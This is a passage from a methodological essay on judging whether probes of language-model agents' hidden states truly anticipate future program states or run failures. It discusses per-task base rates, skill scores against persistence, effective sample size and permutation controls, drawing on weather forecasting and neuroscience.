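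A stronger signal appears near the end of the reasoning. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 attempts per question from four models. Ordinary probes early in the reasoning had an average AUROC of 0.66 to 0.72 across questions, depending on the benchmark, but only 0.51 to 0.55 among attempts at the same question. Probes trained to rank successful attempts above failed ones for the same question reached within-question scores of 0.61 to 0.94 in the final phase. But by then the model has often nearly worked out its answer, so these probes may be detecting its current state rather than predicting a future one.

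These results make some claims of early foresight hard to interpret. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that hidden states predict an agent's eventual failure from its first round of interaction. In a crafting game called TextCraft, their probe had an AUROC of 0.86 after one round, while a predictor based on behaviour was barely better than chance. The researchers kept all runs of a task on the same side of each split between training and test data, which prevents a probe from memorising particular tasks but still lets it learn what hard tasks look like. The behavioural predictor received numbers such as response length and the number of error messages, but no description of the item to be crafted. The probe's advantage in the first round could therefore come entirely from information about the task. Ruan and colleagues ran each task four or eight times,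 so a within-task AUROC on their data would help to settle whether it does.

### A base rate for each task

The remedy is to give each task its own base-rate forecast, estimated from the same model's other runs of that task. A probe then gets credit only for what it adds. For LiveClawBench, the published Brier scores allow this calculation:

| Information used | Brier score | Skill against the overall failure rate | Skill against the task's failure rate |
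|---|---|---|---|
| Current run | 0.211 | 0.13 | −1.05 |
| Other runs of the task | 0.103 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Both | 0.103 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

The predictor that uses the current run looks moderately skilful on its own, but less so when compared with the task's own record. Combining the two improves the logarithmic score only slightly, from 0.350 to 0.340, so the run adds very little to the record, even though the predictor had access to the full run.

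Medical researchers have proposed the same remedy for apps that predict moods from phone data. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, found that about 77% of the studies they reviewed did not compare their predictions with each person's usual mood. In their test on students, a model based on location data was wrong about stressful days 29.1% of the time, compared with 29.2% for always guessing the student's most common state. A more recent study, *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*, also found that each person's average did about as well as the best models.

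A base rate estimated from a few runs is inaccurate. If a task has a true failure rate q and the estimate comes from m other runs, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q)(1 + 1/m), compared with q(1 − q) if q is known exactly. A probe that predicts q perfectly from the task description would therefore have a skill of 1/(m + 1) against this reference, even with no information about the individual run. That is 0.10 with ten attempts per task (m = 9) and 0.33 with three (m = 2). Researchers can reduce this error by pulling the estimates toward the overall average, or avoid it by reporting the within-task AUROC, which needs no estimate of q.

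Leaving out the current run when estimating a task's failure rate also reverses the ranking within the task. For the one failed attempt at django-10914, the other nine attempts all succeeded, so its estimated failure rate is 0. Each successful attempt has one failure among the other nine, so its estimate is 1/9. The failed run therefore gets the lowest score, and the same reversal happens in the other task. As a result, the within-task AUROC is 0 and the pooled AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.81. The right reference for comparisons within tasks is therefore 0.5 rather than the AUROC of these estimates.

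The main drawback of the remedy is that it needs a lot of data. Tasks that an agent always solves or always fails can't show whether a probe distinguishes successful runs from failed ones, and most tasks in the five sets are like this. Running more attempts per task helps. If an agent solves a task 10% of the time, three attempts have a 27% chance of including both a success and a failure, and ten attempts have a 65% chance. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.88 for predicting correct answers from the first fifth of a model's response. But with three responses per question, most questions had only one outcome, and the paper treats its scores for individual questions as only descriptive.

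### Why predicting difficulty is still useful

When deciding how to divide a limited budget among tasks, it helps to predict which ones an agent will fail, and it largely doesn't matter where the information comes from. *Disentangling Task Difficulty* replayed recorded runs to see how many tasks an agent could solve with a fixed number of tokens. With 2 million tokens, working through the tasks in rotation solved 53 of Qwen's 500 tasks. Favouring tasks with a high expected success rate relative to the tokens they needed solved 162, close to the 173 solved by a policy that knew the true success rates. The initial estimates of difficulty came from Laguna's results on the same tasks.

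Stopping runs that looked likely to fail was much less useful. Adding a monitor that did this to the policy for choosing tasks made no significant difference for Laguna. In further simulations, a monitor started to help only when its within-task AUROC after five turns reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. These thresholds also depend on the benchmark. The replay also used each task's average token use, which nobody would know for a new task.

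Ruan and colleagues saved up to 60% of an agent's tokens by aborting runs, while aiming to let 90% of the successful ones finish. These savings hold even if their probe detects only how difficult a task is, but then an operator might save more by declining the hardest tasks before the agent starts.

Estimating difficulty may also require a good deal of understanding. A predictor based on the words of the task description and the name of the repository had a pooled AUROC of only about 0.6 on the SWE-agent and SWE-rebench runs. A hidden state that gave a much better estimate would contain a conclusion that isn't obvious from the text. But this would be a forecast about the task, which the network could compute before the agent's first action. The forecast would be the same for all ten attempts at a task even if only one succeeded, so it isn't evidence that the network represents what will happen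 in a particular run.

### Final outcomes and future states

The failure predictors in this section all predict the final outcome, which has the same label at every step of a run. Silva and colleagues predicted the state of the program at step t+k, which can change several times before the end. The weak results for hidden states in predicting failure therefore don't refute Silva and colleagues' results, even though both studies used the same runs. A probe could predict from an agent's hidden state that its next edit will break the program, but not whether the agent will eventually repair it.

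Differences between tasks can also affect predictions of the state at t+k. Suppose half the houses in a simulation have doors that are open 90% of the time, and the other half have doors open 10% of the time. A probe that recognises only the kind of house has an AUROC of 0.90 for predicting whether a door will be open, both one step and a thousand steps ahead. Readers could easily mistake this constant score for very long-range foresight.

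Damped persistence doesn't fully solve this if researchers fit it to all the houses together. At long horizons, a door that is open now has an 82% chance of being open later, because it is probably in a house where doors are usually open. Damped persistence therefore forecasts 82% for a door that is open now and 18% for one that is closed, with a Brier score of 0.148. A probe that recognises the house forecasts 90% or 10% and scores 0.09. Its skill against damped persistence is 0.39, although it has no information about when any door will move. To remove this advantage, researchers have to shift the reference forecast from the present state toward the average for that house, which they estimate from other runs, using a correlation measured within houses. For a coding agent, they would shift it from the program's present test result toward its usual result on the same task.

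## How far ahead: measuring skill at each horizon

Papers on anticipation often plot a probe's score against the horizon, and readers tend to take the point where the curve reaches chance as the distance the network looks ahead. But the shape of the curve depends largely on the reference forecast. Suppose a quantity has an autocorrelation of 0.95^k at k steps, and a forecaster knows its present value and nothing else. The best this forecaster can do is damped persistence, which has a skill of ρ² against the base rate and (1 − ρ)/2 against plain persistence:

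| Horizon k | Autocorrelation | Skill against the base rate | Skill against persistence | Skill against damped persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0 |

Measured against the base rate, the forecaster seems to see clearly for a few steps and dimly for another twenty. Measured against persistence, the same forecaster seems to improve with distance. Neither curve shows any foresight. (The video probes of Li and colleagues, which beat true persistence only from 0.6 seconds on, may owe that pattern to the same arithmetic.)

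Measuring skill against whichever of the two simple references is more accurate at each horizon doesn't help. Persistence is more accurate up to 13 steps, and the base rate after that. The forecaster's measured skill therefore rises from 0.03 at one step to 0.24 at 13 steps, then falls back toward zero. This peak is where the reference changes, but it could be misread as a sign that the network plans about 13 steps ahead.

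### A new reference at each horizon

Damped persistence removes these illusions only if researchers refit it for each horizon. In the example, the present value should get a weight of 0.77 at five steps and 0.08 at 50. If researchers kept the five-step weight at 50 steps, the reference would have a mean squared error of 1.48 instead of 0.99, and a probe that uses only the present value would appear to have a skill of 0.33.

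The base rate can also change during a run. Suppose 10% of programs pass their tests at step 5 and 40% at step 50. If the reference at both steps is the overall rate of 25%, a probe that uses only the step number gets a skill of 0.20 at step 5 and 0.09 at step 50.

Weather forecasters face the same difficulty, because the normal weather changes over the weeks that a long forecast covers. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) uses a separate reference for every starting date and lead time. For a forecast starting on 15 November, the reference came from the weather that followed five November dates in each of the previous 20 years. The reference for day 20 was the weather 20 days after those 100 dates. The equivalent for an agent is how often the label occurs at step t+k in the training runs.

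Researchers sometimes compare a probe's raw error at different horizons without using the reference forecast, which can mislead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Let X be a random number between 0 and 10. One target is always 0, and another equals X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe given X predicts the first target perfectly and the second badly, although X contains information only about the second.

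They take this as a reason to distrust probes, but a skill score solves this problem. The base-rate forecast also predicts the constant target perfectly, so its error is zero and the skill score is undefined. For the other target, the best forecast is X/2, with a mean squared error of 8.3. The base-rate forecast has an error of 10.4, so the skill is 0.20.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues make a related objection to usable information, the measure of Xu and colleagues. With linear probes and squared error, usable information equals R squared times the variance of the target, so doubling the target's scale quadruples it. A curve of usable information over several horizons can therefore rise just because the target varies more at longer horizons. R squared avoids this because it divides by the variance.

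### The same test moments

A probe for the state 25 steps ahead can be tested only at moments with at least 25 steps left in the run. As the horizon grows, short runs drop out of the test set, and so do the late parts of long runs. If researchers use every available moment at each horizon, the curve of skill against horizon mixes the effect of predicting further ahead with the effect of changing the test set.

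Suppose a quantity changes quickly (ρ = 0.8^k) in 2,000 runs of 10 steps and slowly (ρ = 0.99^k) in 100 runs of 100 steps. All runs have the same average and spread. A forecaster who knows only the present value, and shrinks it toward the average by the right amount for each kind of run, has a skill against the base rate of 0.76 at one step and 0.50 at five steps. At ten steps the skill rises to 0.82, because only the slow runs are long enough to be scored.

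The remedy is to choose the longest horizon first, then test every shorter horizon only on moments with at least that much of the run left. *Disentangling Task Difficulty* similarly compared checkpoints only on runs that reached ten turns. Using the same moments makes the points on the curve comparable, but they then describe only longer runs, which may be unusual. A second curve with a lower maximum horizon can show whether the result also holds for shorter runs.

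### The skill horizon

After choosing the references and test moments, we can measure how far ahead a probe has any skill. Buizza and Leutbecher define the forecast skill horizon as the lead time at which a forecast stops being more skilful than the base rate. They studied 107 forecasts that the European weather centre issued between July 2012 and July 2013, each reaching 32 days ahead. For each forecast, the centre ran its weather model 51 times from slightly different starting conditions and used the results, called an ensemble, as a probability distribution.

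They scored the ensembles with an extension of the Brier score to whole distributions. They set the horizon at the point where the ensemble's average score was no longer significantly better than the reference's at the 99% level, after allowing for the similarity between forecasts issued a few days apart. For weather at a single moment, the horizon was about 16 to 24 days, depending on the variable and region.

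A probe's skill horizon can be defined similarly, as the furthest k at which its skill against the strongest reference is reliably above zero. Using the strongest reference matters more here than in weather forecasting, where persistence is usually worth little after two or three weeks. A probe that only damps has positive skill against plain persistence at every horizon, and its skill against the base rate is ρ², which gets very small but may never reach zero. With enough data, a probe with no foresight could therefore have an unlimited skill horizon against either reference.

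It is safer to require reliable skill at all shorter horizons too. Someone who tests 50 horizons independently at the 1% level has a 39% chance of finding at least one that looks skilful by luck, though the real chance is lower because neighbouring horizons are usually similar. This rule would miss a network that predicts a distant event better than the steps leading up to it, so researchers should also publish the skill measured at every horizon.

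The weather results show how much a horizon can depend on choices that have little to do with the forecaster's foresight:

- **What the forecast is about.** Slower quantities have longer horizons. When Buizza and Leutbecher averaged the weather over several days, the horizon grew by about half a day for each day of averaging.
- **The reference.** They also scored a single run of the weather model, using a randomly chosen past state of the atmosphere as the reference. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure level in the southern hemisphere, its horizon was 21.5 days, longer than the full ensemble's 19. But a random past state has twice the squared error of the long-run average. Against that average, the single run would have lost its skill much sooner.
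- **Calibration.** Before scoring, they subtracted the model's typical errors, which they had estimated from forecasts for the previous 20 years. Without this correction, the horizon for tropical temperatures about 1.5 km up was 12.5 days instead of 22.
- **The amount of data.** With all 107 forecasts, the horizon for the 500 hPa height in the northern hemisphere was about 22 days. With 28 forecasts spread over the same year, it was 18.5.

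The horizon therefore depends on the whole forecasting system and how it is tested, and a better system can extend it. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated from a simplified model that the weather might be predictable for at most 16.8 days. Buizza and Leutbecher attribute the longer horizons partly to models that include the ocean, which changes more slowly than the air. Some of the long-range skill may come from the ocean's persistence, which their reference forecast doesn't remove.

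When a forecast still had skill on the last day tested, its horizon was reported as a lower bound, such as "more than 28 days". The same convention would suit probes, since many published curves end while they are still above chance.

### Latent programming horizons

Silva and colleagues make the best-known claim of this kind about coding agents. They report that an agent's hidden states predict the outcomes of future edits up to roughly 25 steps ahead. They ran two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers several programming languages. Each run could last up to 100 steps.

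The researchers gave each version of the program four yes-or-no labels: whether it parses, whether it passes all its tests, whether it reduces the number of failing tests, and whether it breaks something that worked before. Each label applies until the agent's next edit. They trained a logistic regression for each label and layer.

The probes predicted properties of the current program fairly well. For the label "passes all its tests", the probe at the best layer had an AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna on both benchmarks. Middle layers did better than the first and last ones. When the researchers tested a probe on the benchmark it hadn't been trained on, the AUROC at the best layer fell by only 0.04 to 0.09. So the probes hadn't just memorised the tasks in one benchmark, although they could still have learned what hard tasks look like in general.

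For the future, the researchers trained probes at horizons from 0 to 50 steps. These are the approximate results for Laguna and the label "passes all its tests":

| Steps ahead | AUROC on Verified | AUROC on Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The reference is chance, 0.50. The curves fall steeply for about 25 steps and then flatten, so the figure of 25 marks the bend rather than the point where the probes stop working. Against chance, the skill horizon on Pro would be more than 50 steps, if 0.60 is reliably above 0.50.

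To use the same moments for all these horizons, Silva and colleagues left out the last 50 steps of every run, which excluded runs shorter than 50 steps. This kept 40% to 60% of the runs. They also repeated the analysis with a maximum horizon of 15 steps, which kept 90% to 99% of the runs, and the AUROC still fell steadily as the horizon grew.

This selection still weights the longest runs heavily. The median run, with 52 steps, contributes only about two steps to the 50-step analysis, while a run of 100 steps contributes 50. The effect on the scores may be large. On Pro, Laguna's AUROC for the present program was 0.73 in the main test set and 0.82 in the test set for the horizons, which the paper attributes to the change of test set. The difference of 0.09 is about half as large as the fall over the first 25 steps.

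A step is also an odd unit for this label, because the median run has only two edits in its 52 steps. A horizon of 25 steps covers about one edit. If edits are equally likely at every step, 38% of 25-step stretches contain no edit. In those stretches, the future label is the same as the present label, and the probe can predict it without any information about edits the agent has yet to make.

The paper names several limits. The probes show what the hidden states contain but not whether the agent uses it, and the researchers leave experiments that alter the hidden states for future work. They tested two models, using one program, mini-swe-agent, to run the agent. They note that nearly all programs parse. The list doesn't include persistence, but the researchers suggest concentrating on properties that "often flip", which would also make persistence a weaker forecast.

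### What a probe that reads only the present would score

If a probe detects only the present label, one can calculate how quickly its AUROC should fall as the horizon grows. Neither the paper on programming horizons nor the study that reused its runs includes this calculation.

Choose a random case that will be positive k steps from now and a random case that will be negative. Let a be the probability that the future positive is already positive, and b the probability that the future negative is positive at present. Assume that the probe's score depends on the future label only through the present one. There are then three possibilities:

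- With probability a(1 − b), the present labels differ in the same direction as the future ones. The probe ranks the pair correctly with probability AUROC(0), its score for the present.
- With probability (1 − a)b, the present labels differ in the opposite direction. The probe ranks the pair correctly with probability 1 − AUROC(0).
- Otherwise, both cases have the same present label, and the probe is right half the time.

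Adding these up gives 0.5 + (a − b) × (AUROC(0) − 0.5). If the label is equally common now and k steps later, a − b is the autocorrelation, so:

AUROC(k) = 0.5 + ρ(k) × (AUROC(0) − 0.5)

A probe that reads the present perfectly has an AUROC(0) of 1, which gives (1 + ρ)/2, the same as the persistence forecast of the door. If the label becomes more or less common over time, one has to use a − b instead of ρ.

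Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved the same relationship for a different purpose. They wanted to know what happens when someone trains a classifier on data with mistakes in the labels. If a share α of the cases labelled positive are really negative, and a share β of those labelled negative are really positive, then:

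AUROC on the faulty labels = (1 − α − β) × AUROC on the true labels + (α + β)/2

Future labels are like copies of the present labels with a mistake wherever the state has changed. Menon and colleagues conclude that the best ranking for the faulty labels is also the best for the true ones. If a probe can find only the present label in a hidden state, training it on future labels should therefore produce the same ranking as training it on present ones.

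To check this, researchers can score the probe trained at horizon 0 against the labels 25 steps later, on the same moments. If the probe trained for 25 steps doesn't do better, training on future labels has added nothing useful beyond information about the present. This check is a version of estimated persistence. Damping doesn't matter here because it changes the probabilities but not their order.

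The formula can also be turned around to find the autocorrelation that would explain a published curve. For Laguna on Verified, the AUROC falls from 0.77 to 0.55 in 25 steps, so ρ(25) would have to be 0.05/0.27, or about 0.19. The results for both benchmarks are:

| Benchmark | Autocorrelation needed at 25 steps | Autocorrelation needed at 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Pro | 0.47 | 0.31 |

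The labels could easily be this persistent. Even if every edit replaced the label with a random new one, which is surely too pessimistic, the 38% of 25-step stretches without an edit would produce an autocorrelation of 0.38, twice what the curve for Verified requires. The curve for Pro requires a little more. A correlation of 0.15 between the labels before and after an edit would be enough at 25 steps, raising the autocorrelation to 0.47, and a correlation of 0.20 would be enough at 50 steps. Correlations of this size would not be surprising, because edits often leave the test results unchanged and some tasks are much easier than others.

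This estimate is rough because it uses the median numbers of edits and steps, while most of the test moments come from longer runs, in which agents may edit more or less often. The AUROCs are also approximate. The runs are public, so the autocorrelation of the labels could be measured rather than estimated, on the same moments the probes were tested on. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* has already reanalysed these runs for final outcomes.

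If the measured autocorrelation is at least as high as the table requires, the published AUROCs are no evidence of anticipation. If it is clearly lower, the hidden states contain information about the future that the present label doesn't. That could be anticipation, but there are more ordinary explanations. The probe may be detecting which tasks are easy, which would also help explain why the curves level off above chance (0.50). Or it may be detecting more about the present program than the label records. A program that fails one test has the same label as a program that fails fifty, but it is probably closer to being fixed.

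A more direct test is to compute the AUROC separately for programs that currently pass and programs that currently fail. Among the failing programs, this measures how well the probe ranks those that will pass 25 steps later above those that won't. A probe whose scores reflect only the present label would get 0.50 in each group at every horizon, however persistent the label is. Splitting the programs this way doesn't cause the forecaster's dilemma, because an observer could know the present label when making the forecast. Comparing only runs of the same task would also remove differences in task difficulty.

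It would also help to count the horizon in edits. At any point before the agent's last edit, a probe can try to predict whether the program will pass its tests after the next edit, or the one after that. Persistence would then gain no advantage from long stretches in which the agent only reads files. This would also more closely match the claim that the hidden states predict the results of edits before the agent makes them.

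### Probes that found little beyond the next token

Researchers who probe for future tokens find horizons much shorter than 25 steps. The median run in the coding-agent data has 36,000 tokens in 52 steps, which suggests that 25 steps is about 17,000 tokens. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained language models on strings from an artificial grammar, and their probes did clearly better than chance only for the next token.

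Each probe was a small nonlinear network that received the hidden states from all layers and all positions up to a certain point in the string. The researchers trained a separate probe for each distance ahead. Beyond the next token, accuracy hardly changed with distance. Other probes predicted the model's later hidden states, and their errors were also similar at all distances. The model had over 300 million parameters and completed nearly all strings correctly.

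The researchers call these results inconclusive, which seems right. With 24 layers of 1,024 numbers each and a typical prefix of 16 tokens, a probe has almost 400,000 inputs and may have failed to find the relevant ones. But the comparison with coding agents shows how much a horizon depends on the label, since a test result can stay the same for thousands of tokens.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use a method that needs no labels. They train one network to compress all the hidden states for the prefix into one of 256 codes, and another to compress the final hidden state at each later position into one of 64. They then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and compute the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. Because the absolute values depend on the compression, they compare values only within the same experiment.

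On the grammar, the mutual information ten tokens ahead was about a fifth of its value for the next token. Training the model to predict several tokens at once made little difference. In a second task, the prompt listed all the connections in a network of numbered nodes, in random order, and the model had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. Here the prefix contained a comparatively large amount of information about later steps. When the path had two intermediate nodes, the prefix contained more information about the second than about the first.

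The paper suggests that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might. There is a simpler explanation, which the paper touches on when it notes that the last step is less uncertain. In the shorter version of this task, the goal always has exactly two neighbours, while the start has at least four. The node just before the goal must be one of those two, and anyone can find them in the prompt by looking for the number 2. A summary of the prefix that recorded only the goal's neighbours would therefore give a lot of information about the second intermediate node and less about the first, without containing a plan. To rule this out, the reference would have to include the goal's connections.

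A further experiment comes closer to such a comparison. Each network in the path-finding task contained two correct paths and at least one decoy that started at node 1 but never reached the goal. The researchers looked at cases where the model had written one of the correct paths, and asked how much the prefix revealed about the other. In the shorter version, it contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about a decoy. In the longer version, with four intermediate nodes, the ratio was only 1.45. (These figures are for models with ordinary next-token training.)

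The prompt contains the decoys too, so storing all the connections equally well wouldn't produce this difference. But the unused correct path ends next to the goal and the decoy doesn't, so a record of the goal's neighbours could explain some of the difference. Computing the ratio separately for each node on the path would show how much. If the prefix also favours the correct path at nodes far from the goal, the model has probably done more than look up the goal's neighbours.

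## How much data there really is

A probe can beat a reference forecast by luck, and this is more likely than you would expect from the number of hidden states. The 5,000 Qwen runs on SWE-bench Verified have about 52 steps each, which gives about 260,000 hidden states. But the agent typically edits the program only twice in a run, so there are only about 10,000 edits, spread over 500 tasks. If one edit breaks the program at step 20 and the next comes at step 40, the steps in between share one label and much of their history, so a probe that gets one of them right will probably get them all right.

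### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate. Suppose two unrelated series have one-step autocorrelations a and b, which shrink to a^k and b^k over k steps. For the correlation between them, n steps are worth:

effective n = n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) traces this formula to a 1935 paper by Bartlett. If a hidden-state feature and a label both have an autocorrelation of 0.95, then ab is 0.9025, and 10,000 steps are equivalent to 10,000 × 0.0975/1.9025, or about 510, independent steps. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) expresses the same result as a variance 19.51 times larger. The standard error of the correlation is therefore about 0.044 instead of 0.010, so a correlation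 of 0.05 is only slightly more than one standard error from zero, rather than five.

Only the product of a and b matters, so a slowly changing label doesn't reduce the effective sample size if the other series has no autocorrelation. For less regular series, the effective sample size is n divided by the sum of the products of the two autocorrelations over all lags, positive and negative. Afyouni and colleagues show how large the effect can be in brain scans. They correlated activity in one region of a resting person's brain with activity in 114 regions of a different person's brain. They found 40 significant correlations with an ordinary test and three with a test that allowed for autocorrelation.

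A similar formula, n(1 − a)/(1 + a), gives the effective sample size for an average, such as a probe's mean error. If the error has an autocorrelation of 0.95, then 10,000 steps estimate the mean about as precisely as 256 independent steps would.

### Why shuffled labels are too weak

Silva and colleagues shuffled the labels and refit the probe, which is a common control for luck. But shuffling makes a label that stayed the same for twenty steps change at random from step to step. A slowly drifting feature can easily line up by chance with a label that changes twice in a run, but hardly ever with a shuffled one.

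In the example with 10,000 steps, 95% of the correlations between the feature and shuffled labels lie between −0.02 and 0.02. When the labels are still unrelated to the feature but change as slowly as the real ones, the correlation falls outside that range about 66% of the time. On unseen tasks, shuffling gives the right average AUROC for a probe without information, 0.50, but greatly understates how far from 0.50 such a probe can land.

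Neuroscientists call this problem nonsense correlation. The Transmitter describes a satirical 2021 study in which 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated ten neurons with slowly drifting firing rates over 200 trials, and independently generated a behavioural variable that either switched between two values or drifted like running speed. An ordinary regression found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations.

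Testing on held-out trials from the same session didn't solve the problem. The table shows how often the unrelated neurons appeared to improve the predictions:

| Training and test data | Switching variable | Drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Random trials | 100% | 100% |
| Separate blocks of consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Training only on earlier trials | 1% | 61% |

Harris argues that two series are correlated only if the relationship holds across repetitions of the whole experiment, not just across the time points of one session. For an agent, a repetition is a new run or, better, a new task.

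### Neurons that seemed to encode value

This problem may have misled researchers studying the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Many studies had reported that neurons there encode action values, meaning the reward an animal expects from each available action. Researchers usually looked for neurons whose firing correlated with the value of exactly one of two actions.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied this method to 20,000 simulated neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk unrelated to the task. It classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, though just under 10% were expected by chance. They then paired real recordings from unrelated experiments with action values from a simulated experiment. The method classified 36% of the neurons in a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of those in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised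 rats as action-value neurons.

Doubling the number of trial blocks in a recording left the share of false discoveries unchanged, and for random walks a longer recording should even raise it. With more trials, a weaker correlation counts as significant, because the test treats each trial as independent evidence when it isn't.

Their remedy was to compare each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and with those from other sessions. When they reanalysed earlier recordings from the basal ganglia, the share of action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%, and about 2% would be expected by chance. The stricter test also misses more neurons that do encode action values. In simulations, it detected 29% of them, compared with 42% for the usual method. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, which defends the existence of action-value neurons, agrees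 that they are often hard to demonstrate rigorously, because both the neurons' activity and the values fluctuate slowly.

### Brain activity before a word

A more recent dispute is closer to anticipation. In 2022, Goldstein and colleagues recorded brain activity from people listening to a podcast. Using a language model's embedding of each word, they could predict brain activity from up to two seconds before the word began, and the prediction was better for words that were easy to guess. They took this as evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words.

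In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues repeated the analysis on signals that can't predict anything, replacing brain activity first with fixed word vectors and then with the sound of the speech. Both of Goldstein's findings reappeared, because neighbouring words depend on each other. In a Sherlock Holmes story, you can guess from the word "Holmes" that the listener has just heard "Sherlock", so "Holmes" also helps to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock".

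Goldstein and colleagues had tried to correct for such dependencies, but Schönmann and colleagues found the corrections insufficient. When they removed from each word's vector whatever the previous word's vector could linearly predict, the vectors no longer predicted earlier vectors but still predicted earlier sounds. As long as a vector identifies its word, a regression can relearn which sounds usually come before that word. Similarly, a probe may still recover the present state in another form after researchers subtract it from an agent's hidden states.

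Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In their data, the early signal survived after they removed the influence of the eight preceding words. But if the brain were activating the next word in advance, the early activity should resemble the brain's response to that word. A model trained on activity about 300 ms after a word began worked for at most about 400 ms before the word, so most of the early signal had to be something else.

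These results don't rule out prediction in the brain. Schönmann and colleagues point out, for example, that people read predictable words faster. Bernstein Network's *Language processing* reports on a study that still interprets rising activity before a word as a sign of prediction. Schönmann and colleagues suggest using the predictability of the speech as a benchmark that brain activity has to exceed, which it didn't in their data. Such a benchmark is a reference forecast. For a coding agent, one could train the same probe on word counts from the latest tool output, which contain information about the present but none of the agent's own computation.

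### What control tasks test

Probing researchers have a control of their own that uses random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know whether a probe finds grammar in a network's hidden states or simply learns the grammar from its training examples. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones:

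| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on real grammar, but the nonlinear one can memorise nearly any labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the network. Control tasks therefore test the probe's capacity rather than persistence. A linear probe that reads a door's present position can't memorise random labels, so it has high selectivity at every horizon where the door's position persists.

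It would be a mistake to treat high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a label about the future, although the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes it as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the target property.

Researchers can adapt control tasks to other confounders. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicts whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's reasoning will recover the right answer. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. In one control, the researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

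A control task for persistence would have to keep the present label and randomise only the change. For each hidden state, researchers could draw an artificial future label based on how often that present label changes in k steps. A probe trained on these labels would show roughly what score to expect from persistence alone. It wouldn't show how much that score varies by chance, because labels drawn separately for each step change too often from one step to the next.

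### Keeping runs and tasks intact

Better controls leave slowly changing signals intact. Researchers should start by keeping all runs of a task together, in either the training data or the test data.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed scans of people reading short passages. Earlier studies had split the sentences at random, so sentences from one passage could end up in both the training and test sets. Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that used only which passage a sentence came from and which sentences were near it. With random splits, it predicted brain activity better than the hidden states of the language model GPT2-XL did. It also accounted for 82% and 63% of what GPT2-XL explained in two experiments.

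The split even changed which layers looked best. Early and late layers did best with random splits, and intermediate layers did best when whole passages stayed together. (Many groups already kept neighbouring data together, as *Open reviews* (2025) points out, including Goldstein and colleagues.)

**Swapping labels between runs.** Splitting by task prevents this kind of leak, but researchers still need to know how high a probe can score by luck. They can pair the probe's outputs for one run with the labels from another run of the same task, cut both to the same length, and compute the score. Repeating this with many random pairings gives a range of chance scores for labels as slow as the real ones. If the real pairing beats all but 9 of 999 random ones, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. Harris found that this kind of test worked in all the simulations, though it needs at least five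 sessions. (The study of agent failures used a within-task permutation test for final outcomes.)

If a probe does better on the real labels than on swapped ones, this shows only that the hidden states are related to that particular run, perhaps just to its present state. Harris warns that simple swapping no longer works if one also has to account for a third series, such as the present label. With yes-or-no labels, one can instead pick a single moment, such as step 20, and swap the future labels only among runs of the same task that have the same present label. If three of ten attempts pass their tests at step 20 and seven fail, the future labels are swapped among the three and, separately, among the seven. A probe that detects only the task and the present label will then do no better on the real future labels than on the swapped ones.

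**Shifting labels in time.** With a single long run, researchers can't swap labels between runs, but they can move the labels along by some number of steps and wrap the end around to the beginning. This is called a circular shift. It creates an artificial jump where the end meets the beginning, and Harris found that it produced many false positives.

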